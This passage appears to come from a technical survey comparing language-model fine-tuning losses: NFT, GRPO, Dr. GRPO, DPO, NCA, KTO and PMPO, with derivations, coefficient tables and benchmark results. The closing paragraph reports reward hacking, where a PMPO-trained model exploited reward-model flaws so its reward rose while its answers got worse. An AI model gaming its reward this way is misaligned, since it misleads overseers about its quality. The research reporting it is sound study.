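This is the advantage divided by 1 − r̄, so a prompt weight of ω = 1 − r̄ gives r − r̄. Dividing that weight by the standard deviation of the group's rewards gives the GRPO advantage instead. For 0/1 rewards the standard deviation is √(r̄(1 − r̄)), so the weight becomes √((1 − r̄)/r̄). The minimum c has no effect at this step if it is at most 1, because the replacement value for a rejected token is exactly 1. Chen and colleagues prove the equality for 0/1 rewards, and the algebra above extends it to graded ones.

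The advantage without the standard deviation comes from Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, where the scores hardly vary.

For r̄ = 0.25, the coefficients are:

| Prompt weight ω | Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Same first step as |
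| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −0.33 | neither |
| 1 − r̄ = 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.25 | Dr. GRPO |
| √((1 − r̄)/r̄) = 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 | GRPO |

Within one question, the updates in all three rows point in the same direction, but the rows differ in how much each question counts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write the update for a question as a contrast multiplied by a single number. The contrast is the average gradient of log π over the question's right answers minus the average over its wrong ones. The number is the standard deviation of the scores for GRPO and its square for Dr. GRPO. The same calculation for NFT with ω = 1 gives r̄, so a question with fifteen right answers out of sixteen would count fifteen times as much as a question with one, although the model has more to learn from the second. Under the other two weights,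 the two questions count equally. Chen and colleagues used 1 − r̄ for their main runs.

The equality also depends on the version of GRPO. The original objective divides each answer's contribution by its length, but Chen and colleagues compare NFT with a version that sums over the tokens instead. Under the original objective, each token in a rejected 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this teaches models to make their wrong answers longer, and Dr. GRPO also drops the division.

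### Later steps on the same answers

Only the first of the sixteen steps in each round is strictly on-policy, so the equality holds for 320 of the 5,120 steps in a full run. Each later mini-batch contains answers the model has not yet trained on in that round, but the earlier steps have already changed the model's probabilities.

The match may not be exact even at the first step. Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two programs can give slightly different probabilities for the same model and text. If the stored probabilities come from the generating program, R_t can differ from 1 before training has changed the model.

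The table below shows the coefficient on ∇ log π for a single token, at r̄ = 0.25 and with the prompt weight that matches GRPO. GRPO clips at 0.8 and 1.2.

| Token | GRPO | NFT without a minimum | NFT with c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted, R_t = 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Accepted, R_t = 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Accepted, R_t = 1.2 | 0 (2.08 just below) | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Accepted, R_t = 1.5 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
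| Rejected, R_t = 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Rejected, R_t = 1 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Rejected, R_t = 1.2 | −0.69 | −0.74 | −0.69 |
| Rejected, R_t = 1.5 | −0.87 | −1.04 | −0.87 |

GRPO's coefficient grows with the ratio and then drops to zero at the clipping limit, so an accepted token just below 1.2 gets the strongest push in the table and one just above it gets none. Chen and colleagues describe NFT as replacing this cut-off with a softer decay. This is accurate for rejected tokens that have become less likely, since the push at R_t = 0.5 is less than half its initial strength but not zero. For accepted tokens, it is accurate if the push is measured on R_t, as they measure it, because that push shrinks as 1/R_t. But the push on the log-probability stays at 1.73 however far the token has risen. NFT has no equivalent of GRPO's upper limit, and an accepted token's rise slows only when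 the model is close to certain of it, as in all maximum-likelihood training.

For rejected tokens that have become more likely, NFT with its default minimum gives the same coefficients as GRPO. NFT therefore treats rejected tokens more softly than GRPO only when they have become less likely. Its other difference from GRPO is its steady push on accepted answers.

Le Roux and colleagues provide some independent support for both departures, having derived similar coefficients another way. Their method gives accepted answers a constant coefficient and multiplies the coefficient of rejected answers by R, capped at 1. They argue that multiplying by R for accepted answers is a mistake, because a good answer that has become unlikely under the model would then take a long time to recover. The row for accepted tokens at R_t = 0.5 shows this effect, with GRPO's update half as strong as NFT's. Le Roux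 and colleagues also observe that a clipped objective gives no reason to reduce a bad answer's probability below 1 − ε times its old value, which limits how much a model can learn from one batch.

*Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) multiplies GRPO's unclipped gradient by a smooth curve that equals 1 at R_t = 1 and falls on either side, faster for rejected answers than for accepted ones. Gao, Zheng and colleagues report that the method trained stably for longer than GRPO and reached higher accuracy on maths before it, too, became unstable. Hard clipping is still standard in most GRPO-style methods, according to *Smooth Gate Functions for Soft Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026).

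The difference between NFT and GRPO matters more when ratios are often far from 1. Gao and colleagues measured the ratios on off-policy batches from two Qwen models, covering more than 100,000 answers and a billion tokens. The ratios clustered tightly around 1, and the variance of log R_t within a single answer was typically below 0.02. This corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.14, so a ratio of 0.5 is about five standard deviations from 1 on the log scale. NFT and GRPO therefore apply nearly the same coefficients to most tokens. At R_t = 0.9, for example, the NFT and GRPO coefficients are 1.73 and 1.56 for an accepted token, and −0.50 and −0.52 for a rejected one. The comparison would change if developers reused batches for many more steps.

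### Reinforcement learning under another name?

If the gradients coincide, one might suspect that NFT is just policy gradient with a different derivation. At the first step of each round, it is. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a precise sense in which many such methods are alike. For 0/1 rewards, they show that each method climbs some increasing function of p, the probability that the model answers a question correctly:

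- Plain policy gradient climbs p itself.
- Rejection fine-tuning comes close to climbing log p, if it averages over the accepted answers to each question.
- GRPO comes close to climbing the arcsine of √p.

By the same reasoning, NFT with ω = 1 − r̄ performs gradient ascent on p, and with ω = 1 it performs gradient ascent on −log(1 − p), which gives more weight to questions that the model can nearly always answer. All these functions lead to the same optimum on a single question, but they differ in how they weight questions relative to one another. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to p.

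The equality is less surprising given that, with 0/1 rewards, a method has only two coefficients per question, one for right answers and one for wrong. If the coefficients sum to zero over the group, the ratio of the wrong-answer coefficient to the right-answer one must be −r̄/(1 − r̄), and only the overall scale is left to choose. NFT's coefficients do sum to zero at the old policy. This follows from the mixture identity, which makes the ratios of the trained model and of the implicit negative policy, weighted by r̄ and 1 − r̄, always average to 1.

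NFT therefore gives a reason from supervised learning to subtract the average reward, beyond reducing noise. Chen and colleagues also say that the result partly justifies GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That seems too strong, because the division comes from the prompt weight, which they are free to choose, and a different weight produces Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

Calling NFT "supervised" can also mislead, because it is a maximum-likelihood method in only one of two senses. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "maximum likelihood" for objectives that maximise log p, where p is the probability of getting the question right, and "reinforcement learning" for those that maximise p. By that definition, NFT with its default weight is reinforcement learning. It is still maximum likelihood in the sense that it fits one distribution to the old policy's correct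 answers and another to its incorrect ones.

NVIDIA's project page for NFT concludes that self-improvement is not unique to reinforcement learning, and that supervised methods lagged behind because they could not use negative data. This is correct if reinforcement learning means the policy-gradient derivation. But many people use the term for any training in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs, which includes NFT. Like GRPO, NFT learns nothing from questions that the model never answers correctly.

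The supervised derivation is most useful off-policy. Policy gradient has no exact and practical correction for stale samples, so practitioners add a clipping rule. NFT fits the positive policy of the model that produced the samples, a target that stays fixed as training proceeds. The constant push on accepted answers and the fading push on rejected ones both follow from fitting that target. But the practical algorithm is more of a hybrid, because the sum over tokens and the default minimum of 1 both bring it closer to policy gradient.

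### One success rate for every token

The mixture identity and the theorem both hold for whole answers. The algorithm applies the same formula to each token, using the question's success rate r̄ at every position. This is an approximation, and the exact version can be stated.

Let v be the probability that the old policy goes on to succeed, given the question and the text so far. Before the first token, v equals r̄. After that, v rises when the model makes a good move and falls when it makes a mistake. If v′ is its value after the next token, Bayes' rule gives the next-token probabilities of the two conditioned policies:

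positive: π_old(next token) · v′/v

negative: π_old(next token) · (1 − v′)/(1 − v)

Weighting these by v and 1 − v and adding them gives back the old policy, so a mixture identity holds at every position, with v in place of r̄. The exact replacement for a rejected token's ratio is therefore

(1 − vR_t) / (1 − v).

For the exact negative policy, the token-level ratios are consistent with the whole-answer ratio. Each token's factor equals (1 − v′)/(1 − v), and the product over a rejected answer simplifies to 1/(1 − r̄), the whole-answer ratio. If r̄ is used at every position, the product does not simplify this way, and only the first token's factor is exact.

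Suppose that r̄ is 0.25 and that the model has set up an equation well, so v has risen to 0.8. It then writes a wrong sign, and v drops to 0.1. If the answer fails, the exact loss concentrates the penalty on the mistake, pushing down on the sign with strength 0.8/0.2 = 4 and on the next token with strength 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. NFT pushes down on both equally, with strength 0.25/0.75 = 0.33.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes the same weakness in policy-gradient methods that give a whole failed attempt one negative weight, which also penalises its useful steps. Training on a group of answers to each question provides some protection. If all eight answers in the running example begin with the same token, its two upward pushes of 1 and six downward pushes of 0.33 cancel at R_t = 1. If training on other questions has moved the token's ratio away from 1, the net push moves it back. *FlashREINFORCE*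 lacks this protection because it trains on one answer per question, so for failed attempts it tests training only on the tokens where the model was most uncertain.

The shortcut matters less on-policy than the example suggests. Averaged over the ways an answer can continue, NFT's coefficient on a token is (v′ − r̄)/(1 − r̄), and the exact coefficient is (v′ − v)/(1 − v). The numerators differ only in the number subtracted from v′, which doesn't affect the expected gradient at any given position. The shortcut still adds noise and weights positions differently. With ω = 1 − r̄, the expected gradient is exactly that of the success rate.

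When training is off-policy, the choice between r̄ and v changes where it settles. For example, an easy question with r̄ = 0.9 may contain one hard decision, at which v has fallen to 0.5. Suppose the old policy picks each of two tokens half the time, and one leads to success 90% of the time and the other 10%. The positive policy then picks the better token 90% of the time, so that token's ratio should rise to 1.8. The exact loss allows this because its logarithm is defined for ratios below 1/v = 2. With r̄ in place of v, the logarithm becomes undefined at a ratio of 1.11. This limit affects the better token because one in ten answers containing it still fails. Without the minimum c, training would settle at a probability of about 55% for that token. With c = 1, it settles at about 91%, very close to the correct 90%, so here the minimum corrects an error caused by using one success rate for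 every token.

A sum over tokens is a fair substitute for the loss on the whole answer when the trained model stays close to the one that generated the answers. Zheng, Lin and colleagues analyse this for policy gradient. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ_t for some small δ_t, then the ratio of the whole answer, which is their product, is approximately 1 plus the sum of the δ_t. The two objectives therefore have the same gradient to first order. The same expansion works for NFT, where the loss on a rejected answer changes by r̄/(1 − r̄) times the sum of the δ_t in both the token-level and whole-answer versions.

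For long answers, however, "close" is a strict condition. Suppose a rejected answer has 1,000 tokens and r̄ = 0.25. If each token becomes 0.14% more likely, the whole answer becomes four times as likely and the whole-answer loss becomes infinite, while the token-level loss hardly changes. This sensitivity is a good reason not to use the whole-answer loss.

The token-level sum loses some of the protection that made the loss attractive. If each of the 1,000 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the answer keeps only 0.004% of its old probability. The whole-answer loss would then push on it with a strength of only about 0.00001, but the token-level loss still pushes on every token with strength 0.33, almost as hard as at the start. The loss remains bounded, but the most that training can gain from this one answer rises from 0.288 to 288. The push fades only when individual tokens become rare, so the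 stability of the practical algorithm depends a good deal on fresh samples and small steps.

Estimating v at each position would address the problem of blame but would take a lot of computation. Running eight trial continuations from each position of a 1,000-token answer would mean generating 8,000 extra partial answers. A second network could predict v instead, but Zheng, Lin and colleagues say they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable predictions at scale. NFT uses a single success rate per question, which requires no extra sampling because it comes from answers the checker has already scored.

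## How these losses relate to DPO and other contrastive losses

NFT needs every answer to be labelled correct or incorrect, which a maths checker can do. No program can settle whether a summary is good, so developers often show people two answers and record which one they prefer. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which predates NFT by two years, trains a model on such pairs. Like NFT, it fits a quantity defined in terms of the model being trained.

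### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Before DPO, developers usually trained language models on preference comparisons in two stages. They first trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then used policy gradient to train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a single supervised loss.

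Their derivation starts from exponential weighting, with τ as the strength of the penalty. In place of the old policy it uses a *reference model*, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before training. For a score s, the best policy is

π*(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) · exp(s(a, q)/τ) / Z(q).

The normaliser Z is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it for a language model. DPO avoids it by solving the equation for the score:

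s(a, q) = τ · log[π*(a | q) / π_ref(a | q)] + τ · log Z(q).

The next ingredient is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons. It assumes that people prefer answer a⁺ to answer a⁻ with probability σ(s(a⁺) − s(a⁻)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Both scores contain the same term τ · log Z(q), because both answers belong to the same question, so the term cancels in the difference. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π* and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preference gives the DPO loss:

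L = −log σ(τ · log R⁺ − τ · log R⁻).

R⁺ and R⁻ are the likelihood ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, measured here against the reference model.

The three-output example from earlier shows the cancellation. The scores of A, B and C were 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and exponential weighting at a strength of 0.5 gave them probabilities of 0.245, 0.268 and 0.486. Computing τ · log R from these probabilities gives −0.36, −0.06 and 0.44. Each value is the true score minus 0.56, which is τ · log Z. The differences between these values therefore match the differences between the true scores, and a comparison depends only on differences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function can be written as τ · log R plus a constant for each prompt, so this form loses no generality.

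The loss depends only on the margin m = τ · log R⁺ − τ · log R⁻. Its gradient raises log π(a⁺) and lowers log π(a⁻) with the same weight, τ · σ(−m). This weight is τ/2 at the start, when the margin is zero. It approaches τ if the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and zero once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight, which is the reversed log-likelihood from the first section applied to pairs, could make the model degenerate.

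For a pair with a unanimous label, the DPO loss approaches its lower bound of zero only as the margin goes to infinity, so training on the same pairs for long enough keeps widening the margin. *BSO* (2026) describes a variant called IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared penalty to reduce this overfitting.

In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as policy gradient. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the policy-gradient method that GRPO is based on. These are old results on small models, but *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical survey, still presents DPO as the way to learn from preferences without generating new answers.

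### One device, two uses

Chen and colleagues, who introduced NFT, point out that it resembles DPO in design. DPO defines an implicit reward, τ · log R, and fits it to human comparisons, while NFT defines an implicit negative policy, (π_old − r̄π)/(1 − r̄), and fits it to failed answers. The only models in each formula are the one being trained and a frozen one, so fitting the formula trains the model, and neither method needs a second trainable network.

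But DPO and NFT fit different kinds of data. DPO trains the model as a classifier, maximising the probability of the label given the two answers, while NFT trains it as a generative model, maximising the probability of the answer given the label. This makes NFT depend on where the answers came from, because its mixture identity describes only the old policy's own outputs. In DPO the normaliser cancels for any two answers to the same question, whoever wrote them, so developers can reuse a public dataset. Rafailov and colleagues still recommend a reference model close to the source of the data. If the model that generated the data is unavailable, they first train the reference model on the preferred answers.

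Suppose now that the old policy has produced one accepted and one rejected answer, that it also serves as DPO's reference model, and that training is about to take its first step. Both ratios are 1 and r̄ is 1/2. NFT pushes the accepted answer up with strength 1 and the rejected answer down with strength r̄/(1 − r̄) = 1, before the prompt weight. DPO pushes them up and down with strength τ/2. Both updates are therefore multiples of

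∇ log π(a⁺) − ∇ log π(a⁻).

With NFT's default prompt weight of 1 − r̄ and with τ = 1, even the sizes agree, at 0.5.

The match extends to larger groups. The running example has two accepted and six rejected answers, which make twelve pairs, with each accepted answer in six pairs and each rejected answer in two. If DPO trains on all twelve, its first step has coefficients of 3τ for each accepted answer and −τ for each rejected one. These are 4τ times the advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, so the step points in the same direction as those of NFT and GRPO. For a group of K answers, the coefficients are Kτ/2 times the advantages. Pairing each accepted answer with each rejected one is therefore another way to subtract the average reward.

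### After the first step

The two methods weight answers differently as soon as the ratios change. DPO applies the same weight to both answers, based on the gap between their log-ratios, while NFT weights each answer by its own ratio. The table shows how strongly each method pushes on one accepted and one rejected answer, with τ = 1 and a prompt weight of 1/2. For NFT, it uses the whole-answer loss without the minimum value c.

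| R⁺ | R⁻ | DPO, both answers | NFT, accepted | NFT, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

In the fourth row, the accepted answer has lost half its probability and the rejected one has lost 95%. DPO barely updates this pair any further, because the margin is already wide. Its loss can decrease even when the accepted answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. NFT keeps raising the accepted answer's probability at full strength, because its update for that answer does not depend on the rejected one.

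In the last row, both answers are more likely than they were at the start. DPO's weight is unchanged, while NFT pushes down three times as hard on the failed answer, which is now 50% more likely.

DPO's weight usually fades more slowly than it appears to in the table. Developers often set τ to about 0.1, and the weight then falls to a tenth of its maximum only when R⁺/R⁻ reaches 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A pair of 300-token answers reaches that ratio if each preferred token becomes about 4% more likely and each rejected token about 4% less. DPO adds up the log-ratios over the whole answer before computing its weight, so small changes to many tokens can together remove most of a pair's weight. In practice, NFT computes a separate weight for each token, and changes this small have almost no effect on it.

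*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a positive and a negative part that share this weight, and suggests that the negative part may help DPO generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. But because the weight is shared, a developer can't weaken training on rejected answers without also weakening it on preferred ones.

### Noise contrastive alignment

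Many prompts come with more than two scored answers, and DPO doesn't use the scores directly. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general family of losses from noise contrastive estimation, which fits a model by training it to tell real data from noise. Here the "data" are answers from the ideal policy, π_ref · exp(s/T)/Z, and the "noise" is answers from the reference model. T is the temperature of the exponential weights and is set separately from τ.

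Their first loss, InfoNCA, is a guessing game with K answers to one question. One answer comes from the ideal policy and the others come from the reference model. Given the scores, Bayes' rule says that answer i is the ideal policy's with probability

exp(s_i/T) / Σ_j exp(s_j/T).

The trained model's predicted probability for answer i is R_i^τ / Σ_j R_j^τ, where R_i is the answer's likelihood ratio, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the target and predicted probabilities. For scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 at T = 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.13, 0.23 and 0.64. Before training, the predicted probabilities are all 1/3, so the first step lowers the likelihoods of the first two answers, with coefficients of −0.20τ and −0.10τ, and raises that of the third, with a coefficient of 0.30τ.

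DPO is the special case with two answers and zero temperature. As T goes to zero, all the probability moves to the better answer, and the loss becomes −log[(R⁺)^τ / ((R⁺)^τ + (R⁻)^τ)]. Dividing top and bottom by (R⁺)^τ gives −log σ(τ · log R⁺ − τ · log R⁻), which is the DPO loss. This derivation does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption.

InfoNCA also inherits DPO's blind spot. Multiplying every ratio by the same constant leaves the guesses unchanged, so the loss controls only how answers compare with one another. The second loss, NCA, removes this freedom by changing the game. The model now sees a single answer and has to say whether it came from the ideal policy or the reference model. At τ = 1 its estimate is R/(1 + R), which depends on the actual size of the ratio. For a preferred and a rejected answer, at zero temperature, the loss is

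L = −log σ(τ · log R⁺) − ½ · log σ(−τ · log R⁺) − ½ · log σ(−τ · log R⁻).

The first term raises the likelihood of the preferred answer, and the other two lower the likelihood of both answers, because both could have come from the reference model. At τ = 1, the net upward push on the preferred answer is 1 − 1.5 · R⁺/(1 + R⁺), which starts at 0.25, reaches zero at R⁺ = 2 and is negative beyond that. The downward push on the rejected answer is 0.5 · R⁻/(1 + R⁻), which also starts at 0.25 but approaches zero only as R⁻ does. The first step has the same direction as DPO's and NFT's.

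NFT has the same target. With one success and one failure, r̄ is 1/2, so the positive policy's ratios, r/r̄, are 2 and 0. The agreement also holds for less certain labels. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the first answer and 20% the second:

| Loss, at strength 1 | R for the first answer | R for the second answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NFT, with r = 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| NCA | 1.6 | 0.4 |
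| DPO | any value | a quarter of the first |

DPO's loss is the same whether the ratios of the model's probability to the reference model's, for the preferred and rejected answers, are 0.4 and 0.1 or 1.6 and 0.4. If these were the only two possible answers, their probabilities would have to sum to one, so one could fall only if the other rose. But a language model can give many other answers, so both probabilities can fall while those of other answers rise.

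NFT and NCA reach the shared target differently. NCA's push on a preferred answer stops at R = 2, regardless of the other answers. NFT's push on an accepted answer is still 1 at that point, and only competition from other accepted answers keeps the ratio there. Thousands of fresh samples provide that competition, but NFT would overshoot on a small dataset reused many times. NCA is better suited to stored data because it would not overshoot.

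The push stops at 2 only when τ = 1. In general it stops at 2^(1/τ), which is 1,024 for τ = 0.1. NCA's target ratios then no longer belong to a properly normalised policy, so the theorem that NCA converges to the ideal policy does not strictly cover the settings Chen, He and colleagues used (τ = 0.1 and 0.01). The loss still pushes a preferred answer's probability upward at R⁺ = 1 for every τ, so it penalises the answer for falling below its starting probability.

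### How NCA compared with DPO in 2024

Chen, He and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a set of about 64,000 instructions, each with four answers scored by GPT-4. DPO used the best answer and one of the other three, chosen at random. The starting model scored 6.45 on MT-bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of 10. DPO raised this to 7.34, NCA to 7.52 and InfoNCA to 7.63. Human judges preferred NCA's answers to DPO's 59.4% of the time, and preferred InfoNCA's to DPO's 56.9% of the time.

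Much of this gain probably comes from the extra answers. When DPO paired the best answer with each of the other three, judges preferred the result to ordinary DPO 58.1% of the time, about as often as they preferred the new losses, though its MT-bench score was slightly lower than ordinary DPO's. Training DPO on all six possible pairs gave no benefit, with judges preferring the result 48.1% of the time. The graded scores can't have contributed much, because at the default temperature of 0.01, a score gap of 0.1 gives the better answer 22,000 times the weight of the other, which makes the labels nearly all-or-nothing.

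The difference was much larger on reasoning. This test used preference pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of worked solutions, and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks in reasoning, coding and maths:

| Starting model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral, 8 × 7 billion parameters | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

DPO lowered the larger model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 61.0 to 47.6, while NCA raised it to 62.8. Chen, He and colleagues attribute the difference to the preferred answers, which became less likely under DPO and more likely under NCA. This matters more in maths than in conversation, because in maths the preferred answer is often the correct one. They recommend NCA for reasoning, and suggest that DPO may suit tasks such as summarising, where a label means only that one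 answer is somewhat better than another.

### The mixture identity on stored data

Two later papers on stored data show why NCA and NFT agree. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) assumes that the reference model is a mixture of a preferred and a rejected distribution, with a share t of preferred answers. It models the rejected distribution as (π_ref − tπ)/(1 − t), which is NFT's implicit negative policy with t in place of r̄. It then trains a classifier to separate preferred from rejected answers, using the ratio of this implicit policy to π, rather than maximising the implicit policy's likelihood.

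This loss is designed to avoid assuming the Bradley-Terry model. The paper proves that fitting that model can't reproduce some patterns of human preference, however much data a developer collects, whereas this loss converges to the true preferred distribution. But the ratio of rejected to preferred probability is infinite for an answer that people never accept, and training is unstable. Wrapping the loss in an extra function stabilises training but invalidates the convergence guarantee.

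In *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) instead compare the preferred distribution with the reference model. Under the mixture assumption, no answer can be more than 1/t times as likely under the preferred distribution as under the reference model, so the ratio stays finite. The resulting loss, RDRO, pushes up the probability of a preferred answer until R reaches 1/t, and pushes down that of a rejected answer with strength (1 − t) · R/(1 + R), which never exceeds 1 − t. Writing out the terms at t = 1/2 gives exactly the pairwise NCA loss at strength 1. This loss can therefore be derived either from the task of telling data from noise or from treating a model as a mixture of its successes and failures.

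Both papers have to assume a single t for all prompts, because stored data may contain only one answer per prompt, whereas NFT has a separate r̄ for each question. This is a strong simplification. If a model succeeds on 90% of easy prompts and 10% of hard ones, and averages 0.5 overall, a cap of R = 2 is too loose for the easy prompts, where the exact cap is 1.11, and too tight for the hard ones, where it is 10. The mixture assumption also fails if other models wrote the answers, as is common in public datasets.

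### KTO: a label for each answer

A user who clicks "thumbs down" has rejected one answer without comparing it to another. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such unpaired labels. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The losses are

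- for an accepted answer, λ_D · [1 − σ(τ · (log R − z))]
- for a rejected answer, λ_U · [1 − σ(τ · (z − log R))]

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much accepted and rejected answers count. The reference point z estimates how far the whole model has drifted from π_ref, measured by KL(π ‖ π_ref). To save compute, KTO estimates z by pairing each prompt in a batch with another prompt's answer, averaging log R over these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero. An accepted answer's loss does not improve if its probability rises only as much as that of other answers.

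Each loss is an S-shaped curve between 0 and λ, so the push is strongest at log R = z, where it equals λτ/4, and fades in both directions. With λ = τ = 1 and z = 0, a rejected answer gets a push of 0.25 when R = 1, and 0.08 when it has become either ten times rarer or ten times more common. NFT and DPO would push hardest when it has become more common. Ethayarajh and colleagues defend KTO's behaviour by arguing that human feedback is noisy, so an example that the model fits very poorly may have the wrong label. They concede that KTO can also fail to learn from examples that are hard but correctly labelled. Their argument is a good one when labels come from user clicks, but it is weak for a maths checker, which rarely gets a label wrong.

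KTO also gives the familiar first step if the developer balances the weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio of λ_D times the number of accepted answers to λ_U times the number of rejected ones between 1 and 1.5. With two accepted answers and six rejected, a ratio of 1 makes λ_D three times λ_U. The coefficients are then in the ratio 3 to −1, the same as the advantages.

In their main comparison, they trained another 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and tested it on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks:

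| Loss | GSM8K | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 |
| KTO, without the reference point z | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, with DPO's log σ curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, with a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The last two rows, which replace KTO's curve, are the most informative. With DPO's curve, KTO scores about the same as DPO, which suggests that most of KTO's gain came from shrinking the gradient on hard examples rather than from using unpaired data. With a straight line, the loss is the plain log-likelihood with a minus sign for rejected answers, and performance on BBH collapses.

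KTO did not outperform DPO in every comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on Pythia models, and Chen, He and colleagues reported MT-bench scores of 7.12 for KTO and 7.34 for DPO.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that DPO can favour an answer that most raters reject. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model gives B three times the probability of A. At τ = 1, DPO's optimum multiplies the odds of A by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so B remains twice as likely. At τ = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of 58, so A becomes about 19 times as likely as B. It is doubtful that the result at τ = 1 is a fault, since a large τ is meant to keep the trained model close to the reference model.

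### PMPO: lower the failures and stay close

Abdolmaleki and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took a more direct route from the same starting point as NFT. Their method, PMPO (preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), begins with weighted maximum likelihood and writes the success probability r as one minus the probability of failure, 1 − r. With averages over the old policy's answers, this gives

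average of r · log π = average of log π − average of (1 − r) · log π.

The first term on the right equals −KL(π_old ‖ π) plus a constant. The second is 1 − r̄ times the average of log π over the negative policy. Dividing everything by 1 − r̄ gives an objective to maximise:

−(average of log π over failures) − KL(π_old ‖ π) / (1 − r̄).

The first part lowers the likelihood of rejected answers, and the second keeps the model near the old policy. Many developers combine the two by intuition. The derivation gives the weight, which is one over the failure rate, and the direction of the KL divergence, with π_old as the first argument.

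The identity also shows that the rejected answers contribute nothing if a developer estimates the KL term from the same sampled answers. In the running example, the KL term would push each of the eight answers up with strength (1/8)/0.75 = 1/6, while the other term would push each of the six rejected answers down with strength 1/6. The two pushes on the rejected answers cancel exactly, leaving only an upward push on the accepted answers, which is rejection fine-tuning. PMPO instead computes the KL term from the full next-token probabilities at each position, so it also uses the probabilities the old model gave to tokens it didn't sample. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list the need for a good estimate of this term as a limitation of the method.

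Unlike NFT, PMPO does not bound the push on rejected answers. The push stays equally strong as an answer becomes rare, and only the KL term opposes it. If the KL weight is below the exact weight, 1/(1 − r̄), the downward push on consistently rejected answers outweighs the KL term at every probability, and the objective has no maximum, as with the reversed log-likelihood. The exact weight is 1.33 at r̄ = 0.25 but 10 at r̄ = 0.9, whereas Abdolmaleki and colleagues use one constant for all prompts. This matters little in most of their experiments, because they label the best two of four samples as accepted and the other two as rejected, which fixes r̄ at 1/2 and the exact weight at 2. They chose that value for learning from rejected samples alone.

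The objective for learning from both kinds is the sum of the objectives for accepted and rejected answers, usually with equal weight. At the first step, the coefficients are again in the ratio of the advantages. The KL weight should then be 1, but it was set to 0.5, so part of the downward push is unbalanced.

Their experiments, from 2024, are among the clearest tests of learning from failures alone:

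- On simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, PMPO learned from rejected actions alone if the KL weight was above 1. Without the KL term it could quickly collapse. Learning from accepted actions alone worked at any KL weight.
- On the same tasks, DPO worked well when the actions were discrete. With continuous actions it needed a strength of 20, which made learning slow.
- On a language task, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 500,000 prompts, with four samples per prompt scored by a reward model. Using both kinds of label raised the reward faster than using either alone, and was competitive with DPO.

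In the language experiment, however, the version that used both labels was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model. Partway through training, GPT-4 began to rate its answers lower even though its reward kept rising.

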